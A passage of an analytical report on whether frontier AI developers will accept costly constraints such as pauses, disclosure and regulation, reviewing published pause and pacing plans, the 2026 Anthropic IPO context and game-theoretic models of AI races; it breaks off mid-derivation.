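# Will frontier AI developers accept costly constraints? The premise, the evidence and the plans that depend on it

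## What the premise says and why it is in doubt

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. Many proposals for a safe transition to more advanced AI require these companies to make sacrifices, such as pausing their work, telling outsiders what they have found, or letting a regulator decide what they may do next. These proposals can succeed only if the companies cooperate, and people disagree about whether they would.

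An episode from the spring of 2026 shows the difficulty. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In internal testing the model had, on its own, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic therefore gave access only to a consortium of technology companies, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) recounts. This was meant to give defenders a head start on attackers, but the head start was short. About three weeks later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated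 attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos, the first model to complete the test, had done so in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The difference of one run is too small to show which model is better at the test.

Suppose Anthropic had been following a plan that required a company finding such a capability to stop building stronger models until it could make them safe. A rival that had not stopped would still have produced the capability three weeks later. Anthropic would have borne all the losses from the halt, and the public would have gained very little safety. Anthropic's managers could have foreseen this. The company in fact gave up less, forgoing the general sale of one model while it continued to develop others.

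A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training begins with pretraining, traditionally the most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Deployment means using the model, whether for customers or inside the company. A developer can therefore keep a model off the market and still use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. Recursive self-improvement extends this process, with AI models building more capable AI models that then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since roughly that summer.

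### Three constraints and their price

The willingness premise is the assumption, stated or not, that frontier developers will accept the costly constraints a plan needs. A costly constraint is a limit on a developer's conduct that reduces its revenue, market position, secrecy or freedom of action. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on outside evaluators and board oversight that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Signatures on a document like this are weak evidence for the premise, because the companies gave up almost nothing by signing.

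Pausing is the most expensive constraint that planners commonly consider. Pacing, in which a developer deliberately slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, costs less. Either way, the developer forgoes sales of the model it would have built and falls behind rivals, while many of its bills stay the same. Under leases and other deals it has signed, Anthropic must eventually pay $900 billion for chips, data centres and other infrastructure. Of that sum, $70 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, falls due within twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A missed obligation could trigger defaults elsewhere.

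Still, a company can keep selling its existing models while it pauses training, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted that Anthropic had $131 billion before it sold any shares to the public. A pause of some weeks would be unlikely to ruin such a firm. Slowing down enough to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for could do much more damage, at least if rivals do not slow down too.

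A developer that shares information may reveal its methods to rivals, or to an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with ongoing access much like an employee's. Disclosure can also hurt a developer when no trade secret leaks. In a passage of its share prospectus quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic warned that regulators could use its disclosures to justify treating it more strictly than "less transparent competitors".

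A developer that defers to regulators gives up control over timing. Anthropic campaigns for regulation of frontier AI, and it told investors in the same prospectus that the measures it supports could slow its growth and affect how and when it releases models. Lawyers write such passages to guard against lawsuits, so the passage is a list of conceivable harms to the business, not a forecast. It does show that the company sees its own policy proposals as a commercial risk.

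### Unilateral, conditional and compelled restraint

Unilateral restraint means that a developer accepts a constraint whatever its rivals do. Examples are the withholding of Mythos and Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, which Amodei made without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not believe this at present, and he calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable.

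Conditional restraint is restraint that a developer accepts only if its rivals accept something comparable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion from the October prospectus, that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would do the rest of its pacing only alongside the industry. Amodei's second essay, a month later, complicates that reading because it announced several voluntary steps Anthropic had taken alone.

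Under compelled restraint, the law imposes the constraint, or a government does so through its control of something the developer needs, such as advanced chips. Compulsion requires less goodwill from the company, but still some, because a developer can lobby against a law before it passes and hide things from inspectors afterwards. It also depends on the government, which may not want restraint and can penalize a developer for limiting itself. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk, and the company is still fighting the designation in court, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan,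 2026).

### Being willing and being able

A developer might want to slow down but be unable to. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Investors are a less simple case, because Anthropic's outside stockholders have little formal power to forbid a pause but can refuse to buy shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and a company that the seven co-founders control has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.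 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the shares. That would matter because Anthropic has $900 billion of commitments and will want to raise money again.

Conditional restraint is also worth little without verification, which means outsiders checking that a developer is doing what it promised. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do has to be able to see whether they have. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers in July 2026, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier development deliberately. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories.

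It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is unable to slow down or unwilling to. A company that doesn't want to slow down can cite antitrust law, its lenders and the impossibility of checking on rivals, and these obstacles may all be real. The way to tell is to remove an obstacle and see whether the company slows down.

### Conditions that a plan does not supply

A proposal that companies pause when a test reveals a dangerous capability works only if the test detects the capability, the company stops, and its rivals don't make the pause pointless. These are enabling conditions, which a plan needs in order to work but does not itself bring about. Every plan has some, and this does no harm if the planner states them, because others can then ask how likely they are and work to secure them. *Pacing the Frontier* did this by naming the missing tools and asking the US government to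 support an international effort to develop them.

An unstated condition makes a plan look stronger than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would have a 90% chance of averting a disaster if developers complied, and that there is a 30% chance they would comply. The plan then has a 27% chance of success. Perfecting the technical side would raise this to 30%, whereas doubling the chance of compliance would raise it to 54%. A planner who has never written down that the plan depends on compliance will probably focus on the technical side.

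Willingness is also an awkward condition to rely on because it may well be weakest just when the plan needs it. Mythos was dangerous because it could find flaws in software, a skill that customers will also pay for. A developer's readiness to hold back a mediocre model is little evidence of what it will do with a very valuable one.

### The size of the stakes

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The sale and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The buyers in the placement included Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing power and benefit when AI developers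 use more of it. The shares rose from roughly $82 in late November to above $110 a week later.

OpenAI has put off its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he, too, sees some tension between those decisions and a listing. Basu noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes puts the latest target valuation at $1.25 trillion and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. A company with a falling valuation has an obvious motive to refuse any pause that would keep it in second place.

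Financial incentives also encourage the activity that pacing would restrain. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Leads at the frontier can be short. OpenAI's model came close to Mythos on the simulated network attack about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then came in well above that trend. At the February rate, a developer that made no progress for six months would face rivals whose models handled tasks nearly two and a half times as long. The estimate covers only hacking skills, and the recent jump may prove a one-off.

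### Why firms race when all would rather slow down

None of this requires bad faith. Two developers might each prefer that both slow down rather than both race. If its rival slows down, a developer gains customers and a lead by carrying on. If its rival carries on, a developer that slows down loses customers, and the dangerous model arrives anyway. Carrying on looks better in both cases, so both race even though each would have preferred that both slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beneath the employees' statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

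The argument has weaknesses, which formal models of races make precise. It assumes that a lead is very valuable and that a developer gains no safety by slowing down alone. But a developer well ahead of the field could give up some of its lead to be more careful, and one that feared a catastrophe from its own model would have reason to hold back whatever others did. It also matters what each developer would do if it could trust the others to slow down. If it would slow down too, the problem is mistrust and verification might be enough to solve it, but if it would rather cheat, verification has to be backed by penalties.

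Amodei thinks a "race to the top" pushes in the other direction. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's company is winning the race it deplores, and that a few unconstrained firms competing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei's evidence comes from his own recruiting, and practices that demand little of a company seem more likely to spread this way than a long pause.

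The question is under what circumstances a frontier developer will accept a costly constraint, and whether those circumstances are likely to hold when a plan depends on them. Formal models can show whether restraint is ever in a developer's interest, and experiments can test whether people and AI agents behave as the models predict. Audits of voluntary commitments show how often companies kept promises that were fairly easy to keep. The evidence on more demanding constraints comes from pledges to halt that developers later rewrote and from models that they delayed or withheld. Developers' dealings with evaluators, regulators and legislators are evidence of whether they will share information and defer to others. Older industries have a much longer record of self-restraint than AI does.

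## What published plans ask of developers

Planners disagree about how much time safety research needs, and the amount of time largely determines whose consent a plan requires. A company with a lead of a few months can use it for safety without anyone else's consent. A slowdown of a year or two would outlast most leads, so rivals would have to join it or a government would have to hold them back. A slowdown of ten years would need China's agreement as well.

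*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need. (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI develops slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company, which is two to nine months ahead and uses that lead to work on misalignment before a quick, possibly "janky" handover to AI systems. In Plan D, the company's leaders offer hardly any support, and a small team inside does what it can with limited computing power. A fifth plan, E, is for situations with even less political will.

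Greenblatt's scheme sorts plans by how willing developers are, with a plan for each level, rather than assuming that they are willing. The company's sacrifice falls steeply from Plan C, where the leader gives up most of the advantage it gained by being first, to Plan D, where it gives up some computing power.

### A promise to stand aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. This may be the most that any frontier developer has promised to give up. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

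This is unilateral restraint, since OpenAI would stop while its rival carried on. The company was worried about a late race that left no time for safety precautions, and it proposed to end such a race by dropping out. That would work with two developers, but with five or six, the rest would still be racing, and the clause does not cover them. It also gives no way of choosing between rivals. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), so two or three of them could easily meet the two-year condition at once.

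OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause applies, including whether a rival is safety-conscious, close to AGI and ahead. A company that considers itself the most careful in the field could sincerely conclude that no rival qualifies. The Charter gives no outsider the right to invoke the clause and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that advocacy alone would not give the company enough influence.

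OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the promise to step aside, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides the company. It leaves out the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. One of its five principles, adaptability, explicitly reserves OpenAI's right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Outsiders therefore have two statements of principle from OpenAI, only one of which contains the promise, and no way to tell which the company would follow.

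### Stopping together

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for rivals to stop at the same time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, start from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders acting for them, test frontier models.
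2. A developer whose model fails a set of tests pauses.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are met.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied similar if-then reasoning to a single company. Coordinated pausing adds the third step, under which every company pauses if one company's model fails a test.

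During the pause, a developer would stop training the model that failed and any similar ones, keep them off the market, restrict customers' access to similar models it had already released, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether the research itself should stop. They expect that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and bring bad publicity. The developers who pause at step three would have the best grounds for complaint, because they would bear these losses even though their own models had not failed the test. They could also argue that the pause should not apply to them, because Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and how similar two models must be.

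The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. In the voluntary version, developers make no commitment. They publish their test results, and researchers, campaigners and the press urge them to stop. Only whistleblowers monitor them, and each developer decides for itself when to resume. Alaga and Schuett admit that without monitoring or enforcement the scheme would rely on the "goodwill of frontier developers", and that one company staying out might be enough to cause severe harm. They prefer any of the other three versions.

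One of those is a contract in which developers would promise one another to commission outside tests, report failures and pause, with penalties for a breach and an arbitrator to settle disputes. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, which might in any case violate antitrust law. They also point out that in many countries it is hard to force a party to perform a contract, so a developer could pay the penalty instead of pausing. Larger penalties, tied to revenue, would make that less attractive, but would presumably also make developers less willing to sign.

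Alaga and Schuett see more promise in a mutual auditor. Every participating developer would authorize the same outside body to test its models, warn the others of a failure and decide when work may resume. The tests would then be consistent, and the companies would not have to police each other. But a developer would be giving an outsider the power to halt its most valuable work. Unlike most proposals, this one includes the conditions for developers' consent. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept the arrangement only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were sufficiently objective and their main competitors joined, and "even this might not be enough".

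Participants could also abuse the scheme. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a company that is behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection, since such manipulation would probably need several teams to cooperate.

In the last version, the law requires the tests and the pause. A regulator investigates, imposes fines and decides when developers may resume. Alaga and Schuett want governments to adopt this version eventually, but they warn that legislation takes time, that developers might lobby for weaker requirements and that a government friendly to the industry might not want its regulator to enforce them.

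Expert opinion at the time supported the paper's proposal. In a survey the paper cites of 51 experts, some from AI companies, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing did not commit respondents to anything.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of September 2026 sorts its proposals by who has to agree to them. The first step is embedded evaluators, who would check that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and called on governments to require the same of other developers. In the second step, rival frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law is an obstacle. In the third,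 democratic governments would have to seek terms with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In his second essay he names China as the partner and adds that the United States should keep its export controls.

Amodei does not insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others. The first is by far the least burdensome for developers, since an on-site evaluator does not by itself slow anything down. Development slows in the second step, where restraint is conditional. He writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This holds only if every serious competitor slows down by roughly the same amount.

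He supports the first step by comparing evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who is there by invitation can discover and report a broken promise but do little else. Karpf is right that the first step would not be enough, but it could still be worth taking because conditional restraint needs verification.

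### Amodei's five principles for a law

Two months later Amodei asked Congress for legislation with five elements. The first would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would have government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing.

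The government could also block releases, and even training or internal use, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this but expects disputes over what is unacceptable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorses two other features. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with the law would remain liable for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care. Both would make the package more expensive for developers than a single national rule that shielded them from lawsuits.

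The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. After building a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Because the rule does not forbid selling the model in the meantime, it would slow development more than it would reduce immediate revenue.

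Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, recommends policy and has modelled the effect of the wait. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement (a generous assumption), it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland warns that these are medians of wide distributions. He welcomes the proposal and wants a longer wait.

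Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. That seems right, and one would also expect such a gap from a company whose further restraint is conditional. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

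Anthropic has unilaterally accepted two continuing constraints from this programme: the evaluators and the 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed training one model and paused general releases of new ones. The rest of the programme depends on Congress, rivals or foreign governments. The parts that apply to Anthropic alone are voluntary commitments. Amodei describes them as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and the waiting period as an experiment.

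The fifth principle is the least settled. Amodei wants the government to stop developers from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. A cap would leave a company less room for dispute than Amodei's rule, under which it could argue that its safeguards had kept up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and that favouring the idea is much easier than defending any one mechanism. If so, a developer that endorses pacing has not yet accepted any particular constraint, and its endorsement is weak support for the willingness premise.

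### Plans that begin with governments

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree largely about how much extra time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Alaga and Schuett could leave China out of consideration in 2023 partly because they did not expect American developers to pause long enough for it to catch up.

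The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate. One deal it would accept is Plan A in its scenario *AI 2040*. (Greenblatt's Plan A is a separate document that depends on a similar degree of international cooperation.) In *AI 2040*, a group of countries including the United States and China monitors data centres and slows AI development. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost all tasks, they stop nearly all further growth in its abilities. In 2040 they hand control to AI systems that they have good reason to trust.

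Developers would lose a great deal under this plan. A rule called total research transparency would require them to publish their core algorithms, which are their main advantage over competitors. The rule is meant to remove that advantage, since a company has little reason to race for a better algorithm if it must then give it away. The countries would also limit computing hardware and robots to fourfold growth a year, a limit that would seem lenient only by the standards of the scenario.

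The plan depends on the consent of the US and Chinese governments. It does not need leading developers to volunteer for any of this, which is hard to imagine them doing. The two governments would stay in the agreement partly because each could destroy the other's computing hardware if the agreement broke down. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction that governments will follow it.

Plan B applies if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Plan B provides for a foreign government's refusal, but under either plan the US government would have to deal with any American company that refused.

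The other deal that Lifland would accept is Plan S, a draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. It would also track AI chips and check how they are used. Developers could still sell today's AI applications, but they would have to stop building more capable models for an indefinite period. The draft provides for sanctions against those who defy the agreement and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against AI hardware. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement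 does not yet exist.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Constraint required | Type of restraint | Is the willingness premise stated? | The plan's own provision for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause | Stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI, and assist it | Unilateral | No; the clause is itself a promise of consent | None |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | Spend a lead of two to nine months on safety | Unilateral | Yes; it defines the plan | Plan D |
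| Greenblatt's Plan D | Allow a small safety team limited computing power | Unilateral, and slight | Yes; little willingness | The plan is itself the provision |
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary (Alaga and Schuett) | Pause training, release and publication after a failed test | Unilateral | Yes; "goodwill" | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Coordinated pausing, by contract or mutual auditor | The same, whichever participant's model fails | Conditional | Yes; with doubts that developers would agree | Contractual penalties, or monitoring by the auditor |
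| Coordinated pausing, by law | The same | Compelled | In part; developers may lobby against it | Investigation and fines |
| Amodei's first step | Admit embedded evaluators | Unilateral for Anthropic | Yes | Governments to require it of other developers |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress, then terms with authoritarian states | Conditional | Yes; rivals and states must agree | Government support at home, export controls abroad |
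| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessment, testing, evaluators, a waiting period, pacing | Compelled, apart from what Anthropic does already | The premise is a willing Congress | Government power to block training and release |
| Greenblatt's Plans A and B | Slower development for about ten years (A), or safety work during a lead of one to three years (B) | Compelled, at least in part | Yes; willing governments define both | The next plan down |
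| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Publish core algorithms, accept monitoring and limits on growth | Compelled | The premise is willing governments, as a hope | Plan B, and the threat to computing hardware |
| MIRI's draft agreement (Plan S) | Stop large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Compelled | The premise is willing governments, which the authors say are lacking | Sanctions, then force as a last resort |

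### Willing companies or a willing government

Greenblatt's Plan C, unlike his Plan B, doesn't need a legislature to act. Neither do OpenAI's clause, the first three versions of coordinated pausing or Amodei's first step. These plans need a few executives and directors to accept a large loss, or at least the risk of one, and most would need several companies to do so at about the same time. They are quick to adopt because a board can decide in a week, while Congress may take years.

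Under Plan B and any plan that requires a law or treaty, executives need only obey, but politicians must be willing to impose the constraints. Politicians have their own reasons to hesitate, including a fear of China, which Amodei shares, and the tax revenue and military uses expected from advanced AI. An American law could bind every developer in the country but none in China, so the plans from the AI Futures Project and MIRI's researchers need at least two willing governments.

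Amodei's programme relies on both voluntary constraints and legislation. Anthropic accepts the less burdensome constraints now and asks the government to impose the more burdensome ones on all developers, including itself. Those depend more on Congress being willing to act than on rivals being willing to accept them, though rivals will influence what Congress does.

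## When a developer gains by holding back: models of AI races

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A simple model of an AI race has two developers, each of which can either hold back or race. A developer's payoff is a number that sums up how good an outcome is for it, including profit, market position and the risk of disaster. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The payoff a developer gets from racing while its rival holds back then determines which game they are playing.

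| A developer's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 by racing while its rival holds back, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trusting the rival more does not change this, because if the rival holds back with probability p, holding back yields 3p on average and racing yields 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is always 1 more.

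Now suppose that a developer racing alone would run a serious risk of causing a disaster that ruins it too, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. The expected payoff from holding back is still 3p, but the expected payoff from racing falls to 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is at least as good when 3p ≥ p + 1, so p must be at least 1/2. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. In one both hold back, and in the other both race.

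More danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and still more makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives figures for a laboratory game. Two careful developers, which always take precautions, expect 59 points each, while a careful developer facing a careless one expects 5.4. A careless developer, which never takes precautions, expects 121.6 points against a careful rival and 68 against a careless one, each multiplied by its chance of escaping disaster. If the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be careless. Between there and about 92.1%, both being careful and both being careless are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. Above about 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to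 be careful.

### How two willing developers can still race

Suppose both developers have the assurance payoffs, so each would hold back if it were confident that the other would, but neither can see the other's payoffs. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival shares its payoffs and a 60% chance that its rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race regardless. Then p is at most 0.4, below the required 1/2, and both race. Even if each learned that the other was willing to hold back, it might doubt that the other had learned the same about it, and p could still be too low.

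The obvious remedy is for a developer to promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic has come close to such a promise. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, it has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

Such a promise needs verification, and the worked example shows how much difference that can make. Say that the two developers agree to hold back for a year, that a breach comes to light after a fraction f of the year, and that the injured party then races too. Payoffs build up evenly over the year. A developer that keeps the agreement gets 3 if its rival also keeps it. If the rival cheats, it gets nothing until it finds out and then the ordinary racing payoff, 1 − f in all. With the assurance payoffs, a cheat gets 1 + f against an honest rival and 1 against another cheat. Keeping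 the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

3p + (1 − p)(1 − f) ≥ p(1 + f) + (1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ f/2. With no verification, f is 1 and the developer needs the same 50% confidence as before. If a breach comes to light after a fifth of the year, or about ten weeks, 10% is enough.

Quick detection also helps in the prisoner's dilemma. A cheat gets 1 + 3f against an honest rival, so the condition becomes p ≥ f/(2(1 − f)). With detection after ten weeks, the developer needs 12.5% confidence, hardly more than in the assurance game. If detection takes more than two-thirds of the year, however, cheating is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to be honest. Slow or patchy checks are much less of a problem in the assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this point about states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that they are in a trust dilemma,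 and that people who insist on near-perfect verification have assumed a prisoner's dilemma without noticing.

The example makes verification look more effective than it might be in practice, because it assumes that a developer that cheats loses its advantage once its rival finds out. A real developer might keep the lead it had built up.

### Choosing how careful to be

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. Most later work starts from the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

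Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

A team will cut its precautions until the better chance of winning is no longer worth the added risk of spoiling a victory it would have had anyway. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The team would have won without the cut with probability 1/n, so the added risk brings an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the team chooses complete safety.

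Fewer and friendlier teams are safer, as one would expect. With µ = 1 and the greatest enmity, two teams choose s = 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose s = 1/5, which gives an 80% chance. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, the greatest enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if they all know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind risks losing if it is careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to complete safety. This partly supports Greenblatt's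 Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to improve safety, but it also means that a leader with almost no lead will take almost no precautions.

These results have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and the best of many teams is seldom weak. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own.

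This model is not an argument against verification, because its teams have no agreement to check. They choose once, at the same moment. They learn how strong their rivals are, whereas verification would tell them whether their rivals are keeping a promise.

### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what could move developers from racing to cooperation, by which they meant an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for exploiting a rival that cooperates, and d when neither cooperates. A developer gains by cooperating if

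pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

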